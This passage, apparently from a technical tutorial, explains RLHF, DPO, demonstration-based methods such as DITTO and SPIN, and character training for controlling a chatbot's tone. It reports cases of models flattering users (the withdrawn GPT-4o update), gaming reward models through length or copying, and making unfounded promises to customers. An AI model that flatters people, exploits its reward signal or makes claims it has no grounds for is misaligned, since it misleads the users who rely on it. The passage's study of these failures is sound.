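An algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimization (PPO), then adjusts the model in small steps, making replies with a high net reward more likely and replies with a low net reward less likely. As a kind of reply becomes more common, its penalty grows. The model has reached the solution when every reply has the same net reward. In the second row of the table, effusive replies are 3.3 times as common as before, so a penalty of 1.2 points reduces their reward from 3 to a net 1.8. Warm replies are 1.2 times as common, so a penalty of 0.2 points reduces their reward from 2 to the same net 1.8.

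In practice, RLHF only approximates the solution. Ziegler and colleagues tested this with a small model and an artificial reward. After two million training replies, the model still scored well below their estimate of the best possible score at its distance from the reference model, although further training closed most of the gap. Runs with the same β could also end at quite different distances from the reference model, so for their main experiments on style, the researchers chose the distance and had the program adjust β until the model reached it.

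DPO uses the formula in reverse. Solving it for the score gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Z depends on the message but not on the reply, so it disappears when one subtracts the scores of two replies to the same message. Rafailov and colleagues put this difference into the Bradley–Terry model and got a loss that contains only the language model's own probabilities:

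L = −log σ(β log[π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)])

Training averages this loss over all the comparisons. As before, y⁺ is the preferred reply and y⁻ the rejected one. The loss is the same as the reward model's, with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the score. Each update gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

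Suppose 73% of annotators prefer the warm reply to the pleasant one. The loss is lowest when training has multiplied the odds of warm against pleasant by e^(1/β), which is 2.7 for β = 1, 55 for β = 0.25 and about 22,000 for β = 0.1. With a low β, a mild preference among annotators therefore makes the model favor the warm reply almost always, rather than 73% of the time.

If the warmer reply wins every time, the loss keeps falling as the model's odds shift further toward that reply, so how warm the model becomes also depends on when the developer stops training. As with a reward model, comparisons between pleasant and warm replies don't directly determine how likely effusive ones become.

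Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on a graded quality, the positivity of film reviews, using a sentiment classifier to supply the preferences. In 22 runs with various methods and settings, DPO got the highest average score at every distance from the reference model, even beating PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores. The test always counted a more positive review as better, so the result shows that DPO moves a model efficiently in a given direction, but not that it can train the model to the right level of a quality.

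### An early test on style

Ziegler and colleagues had already tried RLHF on style with human annotators in 2019. They used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which they first trained on books to write plausible fiction. The model continued each book excerpt for 24 tokens, roughly a sentence. The annotators made 5,000 choices among four continuations for each of two qualities, positive sentiment and vivid description.

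The researchers then compared models on 1,024 new excerpts, with three annotators voting on each. The table gives the share of excerpts on which the model trained on 5,000 choices won.

| Opponent | Positive sentiment | Vivid description |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 88% | 86% |
| Model trained on 20,000 choices | 48% | 47% |
| Model trained on 5,000 choices, with fresh ones collected during training | 50% | 48% |
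| Model optimized for a sentiment classifier | 77% | — |

This was an impressive result for 2019 from a modest amount of data. Collecting four times as many choices from annotators made no clear difference, and neither did asking them about the model's newer output during training.

The 77% comes from a comparison with a model that the researchers also trained by reinforcement learning, using a classifier of Amazon reviews to supply the reward. The paper's introduction calls this "fine-tuning to a supervised sentiment network", which is easy to mistake for SFT on happy passages. The result shows that people's choices were a better guide to happy fiction than a program that recognizes happy product reviews. The study didn't test demonstrations of either style.

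The test also couldn't detect when a model had become too cheerful, because a continuation couldn't lose for that reason. The evaluators also came from the same company as the annotators who supplied the training data. Ziegler and colleagues call this "perilous", because a model can win such a test by fitting the annotators' habits without doing what the researchers wanted.

The sentiment model could move 10 nats from the reference model, and the descriptive model could move 6. Even subtle changes of style in each word can add up to a large shift from the reference model. Spread over 24 tokens, 10 nats makes a typical token only about 1.5 times as likely as under the reference model, but a typical whole continuation about 22,000 times as likely.

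The penalty keeps a model's prose natural even when the reward pushes it in the wrong direction, as one accident showed. A programming error reversed the sign of the reward, but the model was still kept close to natural language. Annotators had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write it fluently, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished.

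### A brand voice and a preference for short answers

Recent experiments on tone have mostly used DPO. The worked example in OpenAI's June 2025 guide resembles the parcel company's problem, since the fictional Good Vibes Corp wants its assistant to answer customers in an upbeat voice. OpenAI had GPT-4.1 mini write two replies to each of 500 customer questions. It told the model to write the preferred reply as an "outrageously friendly" support agent and the rejected one as a terse agent with no empathy or politeness.

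OpenAI trained GPT-4.1 mini on 400 of these pairs with β = 0.1. A larger model, GPT-4.1, then graded replies to held-out questions on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 meant pleasant, 3 visibly enthusiastic and 4 highly enthusiastic. The average grade rose by 0.45, from 2.525 to just under 3. Whole-number grades for all 50 test questions couldn't average 2.525, so either GPT-4.1 gave fractional grades or the average covers fewer replies.

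The pairs taught the model almost only which direction to move its tone. In effect they compared level 4 with level 1, so they couldn't show that level 4 is too much. The trained model's published sample reply is still restrained. It begins "Hi! I'd be happy to help with that" and contains no emoji, whereas one of the preferred examples greets the customer as "awesome friend" and promises "delivery magic". One might expect a reply closer to those examples, given such data and a β that the guide itself associates with aggressive changes. The most likely reason for the restraint is that training was short. Two passes through 400 pairs in batches of eight come to 100 updates, which probably left the model far from the solution in the formula. Short training suited this example, but a company that doubled its data or its training time might get a very different tone.

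The content of the sample also changed. When asked about faster delivery, the original model said it depended on the store's policies. The trained model said there was "a good chance we can upgrade your delivery speed", although it had no information about the order. This is only one reply, but its resemblance to the errors that Ibrahim and colleagues found after SFT for warmth is concerning.

OpenAI included no SFT control, and training on the 400 friendly replies alone might have done as well or better.

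The measured effect is much larger for concision. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) started with 18,319 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. The researchers asked GPT-4o to infer why each person preferred the winning answer, then grouped the reasons into 21 categories. Concision was a reason in about 15% of cases. They used half of each category to train two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, with DPO. For concision, this was roughly 1,400 pairs, and the resulting replies were 60% shorter.

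A 60% cut is a big change from so few pairs, though the researchers don't show that it was the right amount. They selected pairs in which concision seemed to explain the win, so the training data would rarely contain a reply that lost for being too short. If the company cut its warm reply about the parcel by 60%, it would have about ten words left, hardly enough for the delivery date, the apology and the thanks.

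Training produced a significant improvement in about 40% of the categories, according to a language model acting as judge. Vodrahalli and colleagues suggest that the others may not have improved significantly because this kind of training suits style better than qualities such as accuracy, because some categories had little data, and because they didn't adjust the training settings for each category. The 60% cut in length is a more reliable finding because measuring length doesn't require a judge.

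### When higher scores mean worse replies

The parcel example can also show a more general problem with errors in the reward model. Suppose annotators' real preferences correspond to the scores 0, 1, 2, 1, but they never compared effusive replies, and the reward model gives 0, 1, 2, 3. The next table shows what happens as β falls.

| β | Effusive replies | Average score from the reward model | Average score by real preferences |
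|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1.50 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 20% | 1.82 | 1.43 |
| 1 | 33% | 2.12 | 1.46 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 2.57 | 1.33 |
| 0.25 | 93% | 2.93 | 1.07 |

The reward model's score keeps rising. The real score rises at first, because the model stops writing curt and pleasant replies, then falls below where it began. Researchers call this over-optimization. A developer who watched only the reward model's score would think training was still improving the model.

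Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in real models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. Its choices served as training data for smaller reward models, and the researchers then optimized language models against those. The true score, meaning the large model's, rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the curve for reinforcement learning was close to

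R = d(a − b log d),

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The term with b eventually outweighs the gain. Larger reward models and more comparisons made the fall less severe. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models hardly did better than chance. Going through the same comparisons four times didn't help, whereas collecting four times as many did.

DPO can also be overoptimized, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same kind of curve fits the win rates of DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 as the judge.

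More comparisons allow a model to move further before it gets worse, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a rule for this and tested it with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(K, log M),

where K is the allowed KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons. The useful distance from the reference model therefore grows with the logarithm of the amount of data, so doubling the data justifies moving only about 0.7 nats further. Going from 5,000 comparisons to 20,000 would increase the achievable improvement by about 8%. If a similar rule held for Ziegler and colleagues' tasks, it would help explain why their extra 15,000 choices made no visible difference.

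Aouad and colleagues tested this on general requests, including code and mathematics, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model to supply the preferences. They picked or reweighted replies from an existing model rather than training a language model against the scores. The exact curve is also uncertain, because log M without the square root fitted almost as well and sometimes slightly better. A straight line fitted far worse, so the evidence for diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for the specific formula.

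A reward model can predict annotators' choices correctly and still train a language model to do something its developers didn't want. Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 human choices to train GPT-2 to summarize Reddit posts. Annotators preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, but the model copied whole sentences from the post 71% of the time, which wasn't the kind of summary the researchers had wanted. It probably did so because, as the researchers suspected, some annotators used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. The copying did keep the summaries truthful, with 26 out of 30 accurate.

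### Length and variety

A small bias in a reward model's scores can have a large effect on a language model trained on them. If the reward model adds 0.01 points per word, a reply that is 50 words longer than another gains half a point. With β = 0.1, the formula then multiplies the longer reply's probability relative to the shorter one's by e⁵, or about 148.

An obvious correction is to penalize length during training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* describes an attempt to do this with DPO-type methods. The penalty changed the trade-off between win rate and distance from the reference model, but it didn't reduce over-optimization and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models constrained to stay closer to the reference, relied more on simple features such as length, so tightening that constraint isn't a reliable way to prevent long-windedness.

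Using a language model as the judge can hide excess length and repetition. When Rafailov and colleagues asked GPT-4 only which of two summaries was better, it favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. In one comparison, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 47% of the time. Asking GPT-4 to consider concision as well raised this to 54%.

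Training can also make replies more alike. The company wants to get rid of curt and effusive replies but keep the many different ways of being warm. Suppose that before training, the model is equally likely to send any of 100 warm replies to a message, and one of them scores a point more than the rest because it contains a phrase that annotators happened to like. After training with β = 1, the model would send that reply 2.7% of the time. With β = 0.25 it would do so 36% of the time, and with β = 0.1 almost always.

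Rafailov and colleagues write that the KL penalty preserves variety, and without it the loss of variety can be extreme. Ziegler and colleagues publish two continuations that a model trained for positive sentiment without the penalty wrote for the same excerpt. Both begin "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Replacing the penalty with a bonus for varied output also produced gibberish.

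But the penalty is a weak protection for variety, because it averages over the replies the trained model still writes, so dropping a reply adds little to it. A model that kept only half of its original replies, by probability, would be 0.69 nats from the reference. Within the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for sentiment, it could drop all but one part in 22,000. Their tuned model wrote three sample continuations of a scene at a police station, and the officer smiles in all three. Neither team measured variety, so these samples are only anecdotes, but a customer who contacts the company every week would notice that kind of repetition.

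### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The sycophantic version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 is the best-known case of a faulty reward in a product. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains ChatGPT's models with SFT and then with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model handled memory and newer data.

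Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the first statement, in which the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Users who click a feedback button rate one reply instead of comparing two, but their ratings affect a reward in a similar way.

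The parcel example shows how changing the weights of two signals can make most of a model's replies effusive. Suppose the company's main scores are 0, 1, 2, 1, and scores based on customers' clicks are 0, 1, 2, 3. With β = 0.25 and the main scores alone, fewer than 1% of replies are effusive. If the two signals have equal weight, about 20% are. If the clicks get three-quarters of the weight, 64% are. OpenAI hasn't published its weights, so this is only an illustration.

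The tests before the launch didn't stop the update. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from users, which it later said was the wrong decision. The users' approval was weak evidence because the new reward came from much the same kind of feedback. If users approve of flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and the test.

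OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had decided that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

### What the remedies achieve

In the worked example, better comparisons are the most effective remedy. If the reward model gives scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the best choice of β raises the real average score from 1.30 to about 1.46. If annotators also compare effusive replies with warm ones, so that the scores become 0, 1, 2 and 1, a β of 0.25 raises the average to 1.98 out of a possible 2. These figures assume ideal training, but they suggest that the company should fix its data before it spends long adjusting β.

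Limiting the distance from the reference model is still useful when the scores are imperfect. Gao and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. At any given distance, the stronger penalty didn't measurably improve the true score, though they warn that this could depend on their other training settings. The cheap option for the company is to save several versions of the model during training, have people read replies from each, and keep the one with the right tone.

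Collecting new comparisons as the model changes can show annotators the kinds of reply it has started to write. This made no difference to Ziegler and colleagues' results on style, but it helped with summaries of Reddit posts. Annotators preferred the resulting model 64% of the time according to one of the paper's tables and 71% according to its introduction. The researchers also found continuous collection complicated and hard to check for quality, so they recommended collecting data in batches. That would suit the company well, since it could train a model, look for gushing replies, pair them with warm ones and train again.

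Another approach is to train several reward models and combine their scores cautiously, such as by using the lowest. Suppose three reward models all give a warm reply 2 points but disagree about an effusive one, giving it 3, 1 and −5, because no annotator compared effusive replies. The lowest score is −5, so training would avoid effusive replies. This works only if the models make different mistakes. If all three learned to reward apologies, they would all give a high score to an effusive reply full of apologies. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies of such methods as ways to reduce over-optimization, and the title of one says that combined reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem.

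OpenAI mostly changed how it approves a model. It said it would test for sycophancy before each launch, give expert testers' impressions more weight, and treat personality problems as reasons to block a release even when user tests look good. In some cases it would also let volunteers try a model before launch. These are sensible measures, but OpenAI's account gives no figures on how well they work. Restoring the old version was the only remedy in the account that had clearly worked by then, and OpenAI could do this because it still had a model with a better tone.

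## Methods that turn demonstrations into comparisons

Comparisons normally take annotators' time, but a developer with a few demonstrations can avoid that by assuming that each demonstration is better than whatever the model writes to the same prompt. If the parcel company has seven warm replies to customers, and its model writes ten replies to each of the same messages, the company gets 70 pairs without anyone having to judge them.

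Training on pairs of a demonstration and a model reply makes the replies that the model tends to write less likely, whereas SFT doesn't single out any replies to avoid. If the demonstrations apologize for the delay and the model's replies begin "Thank you for your message", every pair contains that difference.

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a mathematical tutorial, treat a demonstration as a choice too, in which the writer picks one reply out of all those she could have given. If people tend to choose replies with high scores, the probability of a demonstration follows the same formula as the ideal RLHF model, π_ref · exp(r/β)/Z. A developer can then look for the scores that make the demonstrations as likely as possible, which researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. A small change in the scores changes the log-probability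 of a demonstration by

(1/β) × (change in the demonstration's score − average change in the scores of the model's replies),

where "the model" is the one that the current scores imply. The demonstrations therefore become more likely when their scores rise by more than those of the replies the model would write. Nobody can list every reply the writer passed over, but samples from the model can stand in for them.

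### DITTO step by step

*Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduced DITTO, a method of this kind for fewer than ten demonstrations. It begins with a short run of SFT that ends before the model has memorized the demonstrations. The resulting model is the reference model for the rest of training.

The model then writes ten replies to each prompt, and DPO training starts. After every ten updates, the current version writes ten more replies to each prompt. Training ran for 40 updates, so with seven demonstrations the model would write about 280 replies.

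DITTO ranks the demonstrations above all the model's samples, and samples from later versions of the model above samples from earlier ones. Each batch mixes about 24 pairs drawn from this ranking.

| Share of the batch | Preferred text | Rejected text |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | Demonstration | Sample from the current version |
| 20% | Demonstration | Sample from an earlier version |
| 10% | Sample from a later version | Sample from an earlier version |

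The pairs in the middle row should stop the model from returning to habits it has already lost. Those in the last row also depend on the assumption that the model improves with every round. Shaikh and colleagues say they can't guarantee this, and in one of their tests the second round was slightly worse than the first.

The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. On emails and blog posts, DITTO's win rate was 70.1%. Removing the pairs of two samples lowered it only to 68.1%, while removing the pairs that compare demonstrations with older samples lowered it to 63.6%. Taking all the samples from the start of training lowered it to 57.3%, so a large part of the benefit comes from showing the model its recent mistakes.

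### How well DITTO imitates a writer

Shaikh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to imitate 20 writers, using seven texts by each. Ten of the writers had written emails and blog posts, and the other ten had written news articles. GPT-4 then read a genuine text by the writer and chose which of two imitations was closer to it.

The researchers also recruited 16 people through Twitter, many of them PhD students. Each person described four emails they might need to write and supplied two demonstrations apiece for two of them. They then compared the methods' attempts at the other two, without knowing which method had written each one.

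| Method | Emails and blogs | News | User study |
|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% | 68.8% |
| SFT | 56.8% | 73.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-4 with the demonstrations in its prompt | 63.9% | 53.7% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 with a prompt the user had refined | — | — | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 without examples | 31.9% | 19.4% | 27.3% |

Each percentage is a method's average win rate against all the other methods in that test, so the table doesn't show how often DITTO beat SFT directly. In the user study, DITTO won 88 of its 128 comparisons and SFT won 71 of its own, but only 32 of these comparisons were between DITTO and SFT.

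Win rates on emails and blogs also varied widely between writers. SFT's ranged from 18% to 86%, while DITTO's ranged only from 58% to 82%. Two writers on whom SFT did very badly account for about half of the average difference between the methods. DITTO's main advantage on emails and blogs seems to be that it rarely fails completely, which matters a lot to someone who trains only one model. Its lead over GPT-4 with the demonstrations in its prompt wasn't statistically significant on these texts.

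GPT-4 isn't a perfect judge of style. When the researchers gave it two texts on the same topic, a genuine one by the right writer and one by someone else, it chose correctly 82% of the time. The user study is better evidence in this respect because the people who would send the emails judged them.

A writer doesn't need to supply many examples. Compared with a single demonstration, DITTO's win rate was 5% higher with two, 12% higher with three and 15% higher with seven. Its advantage over prompting also tended to be larger when a writer's demonstrations were more alike, with a correlation of 0.42.

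DITTO takes about 15 minutes to train on seven demonstrations, compared with two minutes for SFT, and it can damage a model's other abilities. One trained model's score on a programming test fell from 31% to 13%, and models sometimes replied, "I have no idea how to write code." The researchers avoided the loss by using the specialized version only for suitable requests, and the parcel company could do the same.

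### Four demonstrations against 500 comparisons

Shaikh and colleagues also tested whether a person can teach a model with less effort by writing demonstrations than by judging comparisons. One of them wrote four short emails and judged 500 pairs of replies from the original Mistral model. Training with DPO on up to 500 of these comparisons did no better than DITTO, which used only the four emails. Comparisons of replies from a version of Mistral already fine-tuned on the emails helped more, but 500 still weren't enough to match DITTO.

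Demonstrations won clearly, but comparisons had little chance of teaching the style in this test. One of the emails promises lab mates "some EYE SCREAM this weekend". An ordinary model would hardly ever write that, so most of the judgements were between two emails in the wrong style. The test also involved only one person and 20 pairs of outputs. If two methods were equally good, one could easily win 6 to 14 of the 20 pairs by luck.

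The parcel company would face the same difficulty if its model wrote a warm reply only once in a thousand attempts. Five hundred pairs contain 1,000 replies, which would include one warm reply on average and have a 37% chance of including none. The annotators would mostly choose between curt and pleasant replies. Their choices might show that pleasant is better, and the model might even become a little warmer than pleasant by continuing in that direction. But their choices can't show that customers should get an apology if none of the replies contains one.

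Even if a correct reward model scores warm replies one point above all others, the formula with β = 0.25 raises their share from 0.1% to only about 5%. A lower β would raise it further in theory, but in RLHF the model has to write some warm replies before training can reward them.

The company can solve this by writing a warm reply and putting it in the pair, as DITTO does. Demonstrations may not always be more efficient, though, because once the model writes warm replies fairly often, people can compare those, and 500 judgements might then be much more useful.

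### What the ideal model learns from these pairs

DITTO grew partly out of SPIN, which Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. SPIN also prefers demonstrations to the model's own replies, but it uses thousands of demonstrations and makes the newest version of the model the reference model in each round. Chen and colleagues show that if training were perfect, the next version's probabilities would be proportional to

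p_t(y | x) · (p_data(y | x) / p_t(y | x))^(1/λ).

Here p_t is the current model, p_data is the demonstrators' distribution, and λ plays the role of β. With λ = 1, the two p_t terms cancel, and the model matches the demonstrators after one round. This is also the goal of SFT, as expected, because the pairs contain no human judgement that wasn't already in the demonstrations.

In practice, SPIN and SFT still give different results. Chen and colleagues applied SPIN to a 7-billion-parameter model that had already had SFT, using 50,000 of the same prompts. SPIN raised the model's average score on six tests from 58.1 to 63.2, while two further passes of SFT added less than a point. From its second round, SPIN also beat DPO training on about 62,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4. The tests covered knowledge, common sense and mathematics, so they don't show how SPIN affects tone. Chen and colleagues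 call the demonstrations human, although an OpenAI model wrote the dialogues. In Shaikh and colleagues' tests with seven demonstrations, SPIN did worse than plain SFT on both kinds of text.

With a lower β, training can move the model past the demonstrators' level. The next table shows the formula's results for the general-purpose model and demonstrations from two teams, with β = 0.25 and a single round of samples.

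| | Curt | Pleasant | Warm | Effusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 10% | 70% | 15% | 5% |
| Team A's demonstrations | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Model trained on team A's | 1% | 1% | 89% | 9% |
| Team B's demonstrations | 10% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Model trained on team B's | 1% | 0% | 16% | 83% |

Team A's model gives warm replies 89% of the time, which is much better than team A itself. Team B's model is effusive with most customers, although only one in five of the team's demonstrations was effusive. The formula exaggerates any quality that is more common in the demonstrations than in the model's own replies. Team B's demonstrations were warm twice as often as the model's replies but effusive four times as often, so effusive replies became the most common.

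Collecting new samples helps correct this. Once team B's model starts giving effusive replies, those replies become the rejected half of new pairs, and most of the demonstrations preferred over them are less effusive. This may be one reason DITTO did so much worse when all its samples came from the start of training.

### When the model writes better than the demonstrator

These methods assume that the demonstration is better than the model's reply. That assumption is safe when the goal is to imitate one person's style, because nobody writes more like that person than they do. It can easily be wrong for quality in general, because models can sometimes write better than annotators, and these methods would still mark the annotator's reply as preferred.

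The managers' own scores for the four levels, 0, 1, 2 and 1, show how much harm this can do. Suppose the company pairs team A's demonstrations with replies to the same messages.

| Model that writes the rejected replies | Demonstration better | Equally good | Demonstration worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | 39% | 44% | 17% |
| Model that is already warm 91% of the time | 5% | 40% | 55% |

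The pairs are quite useful for the general-purpose model, but for the model that is already warm, more than half of them favour the worse reply. Training that model on them would bring back the curt and effusive replies that the company had removed. If all the demonstrations were warm, none of the pairs would favour the worse reply for either model.

Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that demonstrations need to be better only on average, not in every pair. They also prove that DITTO can outdo the demonstrator under certain conditions. This is hard to reconcile with their definition of the demonstrator as someone whose replies already get the highest possible average score. The proof also requires the trained model to be close enough to the ideal one, and whether it is close enough is most of what a developer would want to know. Their experiments don't show whether DITTO outdoes the demonstrator,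 because users compared the methods' emails only with each other, not with emails they had written themselves. Chen and colleagues are more cautious and say that a fixed set of demonstrations limits how well SPIN can perform.

The company can check the assumption by having its managers judge only 100 of the automatic pairs. If the managers often choose the model's reply, the company should improve its demonstrations or switch to ordinary comparisons.

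### Recovering a reward from demonstrations

A developer can also extract scores from a model that has already had SFT. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, show that SFT is mathematically equivalent to one form of inverse reinforcement learning, so the finished model implicitly contains a reward for each token. They calculate that reward as

log π_SFT(token) − log π_half(token),

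where π_half is a copy of the model saved halfway through SFT. If the probability of opening with "Sorry" rose from 20% to 40% in the second half of training, that word earns log 2, or about 0.69 points. Reinforcement learning then makes replies with a high total reward more likely.

Li and colleagues trained four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 demonstrations. They report that the extra step consistently improved on SFT in instruction-following tests and matched or beat SPIN. The halfway point could be a problem for tone, because a model that had fully learned to apologize by then would get no reward for apologizing. The models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained gained most of their warmth early in training.

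*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) combines demonstrations with ordinary comparisons in one reward model. The method ranks good demonstrations above everything the trained system does, and bad demonstrations below it. In four simulated tasks, such as landing a spacecraft, it beat the usual sequence of training on demonstrations and then on comparisons. Good demonstrations alone worked best in two tasks, good demonstrations with comparisons in another, and a mixture of everything in the fourth. The feedback was artificial and none of the tasks involved language, so this is weak evidence about tone.

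Assuming that the trained system always does better than a bad demonstration is also risky. In a cliff-walking task, the system often did as badly as the bad demonstrations, so Brown and colleagues had to change the ranking.

### Edits and opposite tones

When employees correct a model's drafts as part of their normal work, each draft becomes the rejected reply in a pair and the corrected version becomes the preferred one. If an employee adds only "I'm sorry you've been waiting since Monday" to a pleasant reply, the pair isolates that apology far better than two separately written replies would.

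Real edits can change more than a draft's tone. In Shaikh and colleagues' user study, people could start from a GPT-4 draft, and on average they changed it by 0.43 on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means a completely different text. One person received a polite recommendation of the film *Inception* and replaced it with a breathless complaint about not understanding *Tenet*. A model trained on that pair would learn about films as well as tone. DITTO used only the finished emails and compared them with Mistral's replies, so the study doesn't show how well pairs of drafts and corrections work.

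A busy employee may also stop editing once a reply is tolerable, so the company shouldn't assume that every corrected reply is at level 3. If she sends a draft unchanged, she may have liked it or been in a hurry.

A company without demonstrations or edits can prompt a model to write both replies in a pair, as OpenAI did for its brand-voice example. That example paired opposite tones, which are easy to produce but a poor guide to the right level. Prompts for neighbouring levels would be more useful, but managers would need to check some of the results, since a request for "warm" may produce something closer to level 4.

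### Character training

Some developers use similar methods to train a whole personality, with traits such as curiosity or humour. They call this character training. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic does it with Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes or compares replies using written principles. The principles Anthropic published in 2023 were instructions for choosing between two replies. OpenAI trains its models to follow a document called the Model Spec, and mentions SFT followed by reinforcement learning in its account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Neither company has published its full procedure, so Maiya and colleagues built an open version.

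The study describes each of 11 characters, including a humorous one, a loving one and a malicious one, in about ten first-person statements. For example, the humorous character says that it finds ways to bring levity to serious topics. The study then trains three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters in two stages.

The first training stage used DPO. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, received the statements and wrote the preferred replies in character. The model in training answered the same prompts without instructions, and its answers became the rejected replies. As in DITTO, the rejected replies show what the model does by default, but here another model supplies the demonstrations. The preferred and rejected replies therefore also differ in every other way that the two models' writing differs, such as length or favourite phrases.

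The researchers added a small SFT term on the preferred replies to the DPO loss, which discourages training from making those replies less likely. The DPO loss alone depends only on the gap between the two replies, so it can fall even while both become less likely, as long as the rejected reply's probability falls faster.

The SFT stage used 10,000 reflections that the newly trained model wrote about its own character, such as an encyclopedia-style biography, and 2,000 conversations it had with a copy of itself. Comparisons had already established the character and SFT reinforced it, which reverses the usual advice to start with SFT and finish with comparisons.

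Maiya and colleagues tested how firmly each character held by having the original model answer a question, then asking the trained model to continue. A classifier predicted the character from the second reply. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1.

| Model | After DPO | After DPO and SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
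| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The SFT stage clearly helped, though some of the gain may be due to more training. The researchers tested the full procedure against prompts, direct changes to the model's internal activity, and the DPO stage alone. They didn't test it against SFT on GLM's replies, so the results don't show whether the comparisons were necessary. A classifier that detects a loving character also can't distinguish level 3 from level 4.

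Another test measured which traits a model tends to express. The researchers told the model to choose one of two traits and adopt it without naming it, and GLM guessed the choice from the reply. The three models' rankings of about 150 traits had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training for the loving character, so models that had been quite different became much more alike. GLM also rated replies from the full procedure as more coherent than those from DPO alone at least 75% of the time for each model. Since GLM had also written the preferred replies for training, it may have favoured models that sounded like itself. Maiya and colleagues recommend checking the results with human raters.

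They conclude that only the malicious character noticeably reduced general ability, but the loving character, whose description includes validating people's feelings, may have done so too in one model. In their results, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell from 54.7% to 47.4% with the loving character. Llama's score hardly changed, and Gemma's rose by almost 3 points. Ibrahim and colleagues found an increase in errors about common falsehoods, similar to Qwen's, after training models to be warm.

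## Experiments that set demonstrations against comparisons

Several studies have trained one model on demonstrations alone and another with the help of comparisons, and the model trained with comparisons usually does better. The parcel company needs to know what else differed between the models before it draws a lesson from that result.

### What a fair test needs

To find out which kind of data would make its model warmer, the company should start both training runs from the same model and spend the same amount of annotators' time, or the same amount of money, on each kind. If writing a reply takes five minutes and comparing two takes one, equal time buys 1,000 demonstrations or 5,000 comparisons. The people writing replies and the people comparing them should aim at the same target, such as level 3. The people who judge the final replies shouldn't have supplied the training data, because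 a model can learn to please particular annotators without pleasing customers.

The test also has to be big enough to detect a difference between the methods. If one method's true win rate is 60%, the company needs about 200 judgements to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If the true win rate is 55%, it needs about 800.

None of the studies below meets all these conditions.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

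One of the most influential experiments was on summarization, which has little to do with tone. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used 123,169 Reddit posts whose writers had added short summaries. They fine-tuned models on about 95% of these summaries. They also collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries, trained reward models on them, and used these to train the fine-tuned models further with RLHF.

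Annotators then compared each model's summaries with those the posters had written. They preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model 61% of the time, but preferred those of an SFT model about ten times as large only 43% of the time. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, annotators would prefer the smaller model's summaries to the larger model's about 67% of the time.

Some of this advantage came from length, since the RLHF models had learned to write longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered their win rate by about 5 points, though a 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model still won about 65% of the time. At that size, length explained about a third of the gap between RLHF and SFT.

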